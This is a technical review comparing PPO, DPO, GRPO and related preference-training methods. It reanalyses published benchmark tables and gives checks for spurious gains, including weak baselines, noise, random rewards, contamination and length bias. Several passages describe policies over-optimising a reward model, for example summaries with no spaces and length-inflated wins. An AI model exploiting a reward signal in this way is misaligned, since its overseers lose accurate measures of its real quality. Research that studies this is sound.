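Xu and colleagues asked why DPO models led many academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. They suspected that academic versions of PPO were poor. They began with a basic PPO that used 64 responses per batch and added three changes one at a time: normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch, and replacing the frozen reference model with an exponential moving average of the policy.

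They tested each version on Anthropic's dialogue data and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that was not used in training. On APPS, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs passes its tests, and on CodeContests if at least one of 1,000 does.

| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
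|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory APPS problems as the supervised model it started from. Xu and colleagues write that the large batch helped most, but in this table advantage normalisation produced the larger gain in every programming column, adding 20.1 points on introductory problems compared with 4.2 for the larger batch. Their statement makes more sense as a claim about beating the supervised model, which PPO did on introductory problems only after the batch size increased. The order of the changes may also affect the size of each gain, since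 later changes have less room to improve the results.

In a separate test that varied only the batch size, a 13-billion-parameter model did better with larger batches at all three difficulty levels. With a batch of 64, it scored 33.7% on introductory problems. Xu and colleagues say this batch size harmed the model, but they report the same score for the supervised model of the same size, so small-batch PPO may just have failed to improve it.

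On dialogue, the three additions together raised the score by just 0.012. They seem to matter when correct answers are rare and the reward is all or nothing, and much less when a reward model gives every response a graded score.

### The CodeContests result

For their main CodeContests result, Xu and colleagues had each model write 1,000 programs per problem. They ran these on the public examples in the problem statement and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

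| Model | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B with clustering | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, supervised | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| Code Llama 34B, DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Code Llama 34B, iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Code Llama 34B, PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

The PPO-trained model scored 22.4% on the test set, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 program-writing system, although AlphaCode scored higher on the validation set. This comparison is weak evidence about PPO because the two systems started from different pretrained models. The 7.2-point gain over the supervised Code Llama on the test set is a better measure of PPO's contribution.

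DPO's zero is harder to interpret. After one pass over the data, the model wrote mostly meaningless code, which suggests a failed run more than a fair measurement of the method. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the data set, while PPO learned from tests of programs the model had just written. Iterative DPO reduces this difference by generating new responses, labelling them and training on the resulting pairs, but it also scored below the supervised model.

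The claim that PPO surpassed the other methods "in all cases" is slightly too strong. With Code Llama 7B, the supervised model outscored PPO at every APPS level, by up to 0.6 points. With Llama 2 on a safety data set, iterative DPO gave safe answers 99.9% of the time and PPO 99.5%, although PPO's answers scored much higher for helpfulness.

### The same dialogue data, with opposite results

The two papers' main claims are compatible. Xu and colleagues didn't test REINFORCE or RLOO, so PPO could beat DPO and still lose to RLOO. The papers' results for PPO and DPO do conflict on Anthropic's dialogue data, where both teams trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the data set's preferred ones.

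| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | 32.0% wins | 61.9% wins |
| Xu and colleagues | 57% wins, 21% ties | 55% wins, 21% ties |

If a tie counts as half a win, DPO scores 65.5% in the second row and 61.9% in the first, while PPO scores 67.5% and 32.0%. The teams roughly agree about DPO, so they disagree almost entirely about PPO. Their PPO settings differed in several ways.

| Setting for dialogue | Ahmadian and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
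|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B |
| Responses per batch | 2,048 | 512 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 2 | 4 in each pass |
| Policy learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Value learning rate | Not stated | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $\lambda$ | Not stated for the PPO baseline | 1 |
| KL coefficient | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Reference model | Initial policy | Moving average |

A small batch can't explain PPO's weak performance, because Ahmadian and colleagues used the larger batch size. The other two additions are also unlikely to explain it, because basic PPO without them scored 0.706 on dialogue in Xu and colleagues' ablation, well above the 0.611 they report for DPO.

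The value of $\lambda$ is a better candidate. The vanilla policy gradient, which uses $\lambda = 1$ as Xu and colleagues did, closes 20.3 of the 29.9 points between PPO and DPO in the first team's Llama results. Even if $\lambda$ caused all of that improvement, about a third of the gap would need another explanation, possibly the tenfold difference in learning rate. Ahmadian and colleagues tried $10^{-5}$ for PPO and rejected it, but the best rate may depend on the other settings.

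Response length probably also contributed. The first team's PPO dialogue responses were about a sixth as long as DPO's, which averaged 104.4 tokens, and GPT-4 may favour longer answers. Length isn't the only factor, since RLOO beat DPO with responses of about 60 tokens.

The second team's evidence for PPO over DPO on dialogue is also fairly weak. In a comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO, 45% to 29%, which makes a real advantage more likely. But tuning can plausibly move PPO from far behind DPO to slightly ahead, and that change is much larger than any advantage either team has shown for a well-tuned PPO on dialogue.

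### Can DPO favour responses outside its data?

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer PPO. Suppose there are only three possible responses and the data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred A to B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this case the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for A and B. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while choosing C, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. PPO can't learn such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never produces.

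That last step depends on the reference model giving C a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't normally do. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO would also choose C 90% of the time if the reward model scored C just 0.84 above A and gave B a very low score. The single comparison doesn't include C, so a reward model could make that mistake without raising its loss. If the reference model gives every response some probability, then for each policy that DPO allows, there is a reward model that would lead PPO to the same policy.

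A loss can allow an outcome that training does not produce. If the policy had a separate, adjustable score for each response, the DPO gradient would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, and C's probability would fall slightly. A neural network shares weights between responses, so C's score can rise as a side effect. Xu and colleagues saw this in small networks with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO still learned the right policy.

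The part of the argument that still holds is about feedback during training. If PPO starts to favour an unusual response, the model will generate that response, the reward model will score it, and the KL penalty will apply to it. DPO has no such check. PPO's check depends on the accuracy of the reward model, however, and it can fail, as the over-optimised summaries with no spaces between words show.

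Experiments with larger models support the narrower claim that DPO's performance drops more than PPO's when the training data look unlike the model's own responses. On the APPS programming benchmark, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from one fine-tuned on similar programs. With PPO, the corresponding figures were 13.8% and 15.1%. These results don't establish that the mismatch in the data caused DPO's lower score, because fine-tuning also made the starting model better at the task.

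### A smaller gap when both methods use the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five preference data sets. For each set, they trained the PPO reward model on the same comparisons as DPO and took PPO's prompts from that set. They averaged scores from 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

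PPO did better on all five data sets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. The average gap was statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the data.

| Change | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of 14 preference data sets, with DPO | +9.5 |
| From the supervised model to DPO on the best data | +4.2 |
| From DPO to PPO, average of five data sets | +0.7 |
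| From a 13B to a 70B reward model, with PPO | +0.6 |
| Adding more mathematics and programming prompts | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The same final change lowered performance by 6.9 points in a run with Llama 3 8B, ten times the average difference between the algorithms. Larger reward models helped more on particular skills. With a 70B reward model, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%.

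Results also varied a lot within categories. PPO beat DPO by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of that gain came from one data set, Chatbot Arena, where it led by 12.1 points. Its 2.9-point gain on coding is more convincing because it appeared on all five data sets. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot runs. For DPO they tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$. For PPO they varied the KL coefficient, batch size, number of passes and number of responses per prompt. Their final PPO used $\lambda = 0.95$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and it roughly matched DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data (57.9 and 57.8). So a $\lambda$ below 1 doesn't always ruin PPO on this kind of data, and $\lambda$ may not explain as much of the earlier disagreement as the Llama results suggest. But these are benchmark scores rather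 than GPT-4's choices between responses, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Ivison and colleagues also got PPO to work with batches of 64, the size that Xu and colleagues blamed for poor results. They normalised the advantages and took one gradient step per batch, so every update used fresh responses. When they generated 512 responses at a time and still updated on 64, the later updates used responses from an earlier version of the model, and training became unstable. They traced the instability to a value model that learned too slowly, and fixed it by recomputing the log-probabilities and value estimates before each update.

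The larger generation batch cut training time from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That loss nearly equals PPO's average advantage over DPO. Generating four responses per prompt recovered most of the loss but used up some of the time saved. DPO needs no generation during training, whereas generation took more than 95% of PPO's time. A team with a fixed budget could reasonably choose DPO and spend the savings on better preference data.

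### PPO and GRPO since 2025

For reasoning tasks with checkable answers, the main alternative to PPO is now GRPO. In December 2025, Lian compared PPO, GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle and testing it on four other benchmarks, including BBH and MMLU-Pro, which contain difficult questions on many subjects.

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
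|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BBH | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

GRPO leads PPO by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.1 points on three benchmarks and trails by 0.4 on MATH. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. Lian reports no repeated runs. These results therefore don't show whether PPO or GRPO is better. DAPO's lead is larger, but it appeared only with dynamic sampling switched off, the part of DAPO that replaces groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

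The tuning was also uneven. Lian varied the learning rate and entropy bonus for PPO, and the number of responses per prompt (two, four or eight) and the KL coefficient for GRPO. More responses improved GRPO but took more compute, while PPO needed compute for a value model, and the comparison wasn't matched for compute. The paper also measures only how well training on Countdown transfers to other tasks, which may not show which algorithm learns a task best.

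Yuan and colleagues' AIME results, described earlier, show a much clearer difference between GRPO and PPO, but which method did better depended on how PPO was set up. GRPO did far better than PPO did with the usual settings, but worse than PPO did with a pre-trained value model and separate values of $\lambda$. The improved PPO benefited from searches over $\lambda$ and the length of pre-training, two settings that GRPO doesn't have, and pre-training the value model also takes extra compute.

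Open-Reasoner-Zero's success with plain PPO doesn't settle the question either. Its lead over DeepSeek's comparable model can't be credited to the algorithm alone. It also used far fewer training steps, but the number of steps is a poor measure of compute unless each step generates the same amount of text.

### What a fair comparison needs

None of the four papers that compare PPO with its rivals here gives every method equal conditions.

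| | Training information | Tuning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Same preference data | Mainly learning rates | RLOO probably generated more text than PPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Different for PPO and DPO on CodeContests | Three additions for PPO, batch size for DPO | Up to 16 passes over the prompts for PPO, one or two for DPO |
| Ivison and colleagues | Same preference data | Pilot searches for both | Much more for PPO |
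| Lian | Same task and reward | Different settings for each method | Not matched |

A comparison should use the same starting model, prompts and preference data or reward check for every method. This is difficult with DPO, which can't use new prompts until someone generates and labels responses to them. PPO's ability to use prompts without labelled responses is an advantage, but a study should measure it separately from the effect of the loss.

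Equal tuning means searching equally hard for good settings for each method, because the best settings usually differ between methods. A learning rate that suits RLOO may be wrong for a method that also trains a value model. PPO has more settings, so the same number of trial runs covers a smaller share of the possible combinations. Reporting each method's best result after, say, 5, 20 and 50 trials would show whether PPO is worse or only harder to tune. This difference matters most to teams with small budgets.

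Comparisons of these methods should count the compute used for generation, scoring, the value model and any pre-training, preferably in processor hours on the same hardware. Results at several compute budgets are more useful than one final score, because DPO may lead after ten hours but fall behind PPO by sixty.

Researchers should also vary the algorithm and its details separately, as Engstrom and colleagues did for PPO and TRPO. Ahmadian and colleagues included a vanilla policy gradient in their experiments. Without that comparison, nearly all of the improvement from changing PPO's settings would have looked like a benefit of REINFORCE.

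Finally, all models need the same evaluation, including the same limit on response length. When Lian tested one small reasoning model with different limits, its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 52.2% at 2,500 tokens to 73.4% at 16,000. If one training method produces longer answers than another, a tight limit can determine which method scores higher.

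## Checking whether a reported gain is real

Few papers meet all of these conditions, so a reader often has to judge a gain from one table of scores before and after training. The gain may come from the method, but it may also come from a starting score that was too low, chance, something the model could already do, longer answers, or a judge that shares the reward model's mistakes. A reader can check for most of these other explanations from the paper alone.

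Most of the re-tests below concern GRPO and similar methods on mathematics with verifiable rewards, not PPO on human preferences, but the evidence about length comes from PPO.

### The starting model's score

In 2025 several popular papers reported that reinforcement learning improved reasoning with hardly any supervision. Some used one training example, some used the model's own confidence as the reward, and one used random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of them in the post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in the model developer's release or in a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had significantly under-reported the starting score. In quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when properly evaluated.

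Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, call this an attempted replication, although it was only a comparison of published numbers. They also cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. In 60 of those papers, the researchers under-reported how well the numerical methods did.

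The post's first case is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training with random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They reported a score of 49.4% before training. Chandak and colleagues put it at 64.3%, from a standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and two other papers report 63.6% and 64.8%. The gains are considerably smaller when measured from any of these higher scores.

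| Reward in training | Gain over 49.4% | Final score | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Majority answer of the starting model | 27.1 | 76.5% | 12.2 |
| Correct answer to a single problem | 26.0 | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Answer in the requested format | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

The last column isn't a corrected gain, because its two scores come from different evaluation set-ups. A better set-up might add 15 points to the starting model only, or to every model, which would leave the gains unchanged. A reader raised this objection with Chandak and colleagues, who replied that they knew of no released models to test it on. They agreed that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a milder criticism than calling the conclusions false.

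A model's starting score can be too low because of an unsuitable sampling temperature, a short token limit, a missing example in the prompt, or a grading program that fails to find the answer in the response. If a model solves 64% of the problems but puts only 77% of its answers in the form the program expects, it will score about 49%. Training that teaches it only that form will then raise its score by about 15 points, even though it solves no more problems than before.

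Shao and colleagues' own results show how much the prompt matters. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team's follow-up post, reports that meaningless LaTeX placeholder text in the prompt added 19.4 points, bringing the score to 68.8%, only 2 points below the model trained on random rewards. The team says its training results hold across several prompts, but changing the prompt requires no training, so the best simple prompt is a fairer baseline than the default one.

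### Chance

On a test of $n$ problems, the standard error of a score $p$ from one run is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

One year's AIME has 30 problems, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 percentage points. For MATH-500 at the same accuracy, it is 2.2 points.

Many papers have the model answer each problem several times and report the average. This removes the luck in individual answers but not the luck in which problems the test happens to contain. Suppose a model solves half of all problems of this type 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its standard errors on a 30-problem test would be:

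| Answers per problem | If one repeats the same 30 problems | If one draws 30 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 32 | 1.0 point | 7.4 points |

With 32 answers per problem, the score is precise as a description of those 30 problems and still a rough guide to mathematical ability.

Part of this noise cancels when two models take the same test, but a large gap can still arise by chance. Suppose one model solves 15 of 30 problems and another solves 18, a gap of 10 points. If they differ on nine problems, the second solves six that the first misses, and the first solves three that the second misses. Two equally good models that differ on nine problems would split them at least that unevenly about half the time. The 10.2-point gain that Shao and colleagues report for random rewards on AIME 2024 amounts to about three problems, and VC-PPO's lead over GRPO in the 8,000-token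 AIME comparison amounts to fewer than two.

Results also vary between training runs, and testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't measure that variation. Suppose three training runs with different seeds gain 1, 4 and 7 points. The average is 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 11.5. Readers can't estimate this spread from a paper that reports one training run, however many answers per problem it averages.

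A reported gain may come from a run in which the policy was never trained. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, ran PPO on models with 70 to 410 million parameters, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained in place of the full model. They found that some library code silently froze the adapters. PPO still generated text and computed losses as usual, but the policy did not change. Any gain from such a run is noise, so it is worth confirming that the weights have changed.

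Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that mathematics scores were highly sensitive to random seeds, decoding settings and prompt format, and even to hardware and software. They then re-evaluated recent methods under one standard set-up, which avoids the main weakness of Chandak and colleagues' comparison. Most of the reinforcement learning methods still improved scores, but by far less than their developers had claimed, and they tended to overfit, especially on small tests such as AIME 2024. The gains from supervised fine-tuning generalised better.

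### What a random reward can teach

A gain can be much larger than the noise even when the reward contributed little to it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the algorithm, the data, the value estimates and the decoding settings can all affect a result that researchers credit to the reward. Training with a random reward is a useful control because it removes the information in the reward and keeps everything else the same.

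In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, each response received a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Even if most of the rewarded responses were correct, that would not explain the 21.4-point gain, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and most of the penalised responses would then be correct too.

Training with random rewards raised the share of the model's answers that contained Python code from 65% to an eventual 95.6%. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote the supposed output itself. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) If the two accuracies had stayed the same, the increase in code use alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which is roughly half of the gain.

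Shao and colleagues think the clip caused the shift. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, but the clip blocks some of these changes. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the clip's upper limit, so the clip can only block decreases, and on balance the token becomes more probable. This would strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. When the team removed the clip in three ways, the gain did not appear within 650 steps, although performance in unclipped runs with other seeds rose or fell unpredictably.

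The effect depended strongly on the model. Random and other uninformative rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Challenges to the clipping explanation

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated the bias using a problem with only two actions, equally good on average. REINFORCE behaved as expected, while GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy preferred. An uninformative reward can therefore move a GRPO policy in a consistent direction, but this experiment is too simple to show that the effect is large enough to explain the mathematics scores.

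In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the clip's effect is too small to explain the gain. When they repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the clip never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without the clip and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction.

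That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because a steady bias adds up over many steps while noise partly cancels. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal averages zero, so it is noise. If the steps were independent, the accumulated effect of a bias 17 times smaller than the noise would match that of the noise after about $17^2$, or roughly 290, steps, and the results in *Spurious Rewards* come from runs of 300. However, the bias may be much smaller than this bound allows, and the unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is.

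Chen and colleagues suggest that the strength of the model matters more. They measure how much advantage random rewards take away from correct responses. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

If a response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, correct rewards give the correct responses in a group of 16 a total advantage of 1.75, whether 14 or 2 of the 16 are correct. Random rewards give them a total of zero on average, so the expected loss is 1.75 in both cases. The formula for this loss can explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less than those of a model near 50%, but not why they should rise.

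Random rewards can also raise the scores of models outside the Qwen family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without the clip, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with the clip.

A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Qwen2.5 models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues reply that a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model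 didn't improve much, while the distilled Llama did. But they say the distilled Llama's base model and teacher also show contamination on MATH-500, so this comparison can't rule contamination out.

A later paper, *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), finds that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the pretrained model can already do the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were narrowly mathematical. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, both tests of competition mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) treats the cause as an open question, partly because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

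A gain is more convincing if it exceeds the gain from random rewards, appears in more than one model family, and holds on problems written after the model's training data was collected. A benchmark's held-out problems are a weaker test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test set.

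### Applying these checks to PPO on preferences

None of the random-reward experiments described here used PPO with a learned reward model, so they don't show that PPO's gains on preferences are false. PPO has the same clip as GRPO, so the same drift could occur in principle. But RLHF usually adds a KL penalty, whereas Chen and colleagues, following Shao and colleagues' settings, used none. Even a poor reward model carries some information if it was trained on human choices. Memorised answers matter less when people compare summaries, but they can still affect benchmark averages that include mathematics, such as those of Ivison and colleagues.

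The problem of weak starting scores does carry over to preference training. The starting model is usually a supervised fine-tuned one, and an error in that fine-tuning can leave it unable to end its answers. PPO could then win many comparisons just by learning to stop. Before crediting PPO with better writing, a reader should check how often each model reaches the length limit.

### Longer answers

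Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of PPO's success comes from longer responses. In three settings, they found that length accounted for most of the rise in reward. They then trained with a reward that measured only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model. They traced the bias towards length mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data. The models they used are now obsolete, but a length-only reward is still a good control for preference training, much as a random reward is for training on mathematics.

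A small bias in the judge can create an apparent gain. Suppose two models write equally well, but the trained one gives the longer response in 80% of comparisons, and the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. The trained model then wins $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of comparisons. Splitting the comparisons by length reveals the problem. The trained model wins 60% of the time when its response is longer and 40% when it is shorter, so its win rate is 50% if the two groups are weighted equally.

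Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) built a similar correction into AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges chat responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fits a regression to the judge's choices and predicts the win rate if both responses were the same length. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, from 0.94 to 0.98, so the adjustment seems to remove more bias than real quality.

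Adjusting for length can still remove some real quality, so an adjusted result is most useful next to the unadjusted one. Stiennon and colleagues' result, for example, fell from about 70% to 65% after adjustment. When a paper compares two algorithms, it also helps to check how each program averages its loss, because that choice alone can change response length.

### The judge and the reward

PPO is designed to raise the reward model's score, so a higher score is weak evidence of better quality, as Huang and colleagues' two over-optimised 1B runs showed. Using a different model as the judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the reward model's. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons will probably both favour length or confident phrasing, and a chat model used as a judge may have learned similar preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* says that chat evaluations with model judges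 began as imitations of RLHF training. If a language model also supplied the preference labels, using the same model as the judge mostly tests whether the policy learned that model's preferences.

Haque and colleagues' PPO study shows how to look for such overlap. They created their preference pairs automatically, using a good text as the preferred one and producing the rejected one by cutting it short, shuffling its sentences or substituting a text on another subject. They compared policies using one shared reward model, which avoids the problem that separately trained reward models have different zero points. But if that shared model was trained on the same kind of pairs, a high score mainly means that a text is complete, in order and on topic. Testing whether people would prefer the text requires human raters, or at least a judge that had no part in creating the training data.
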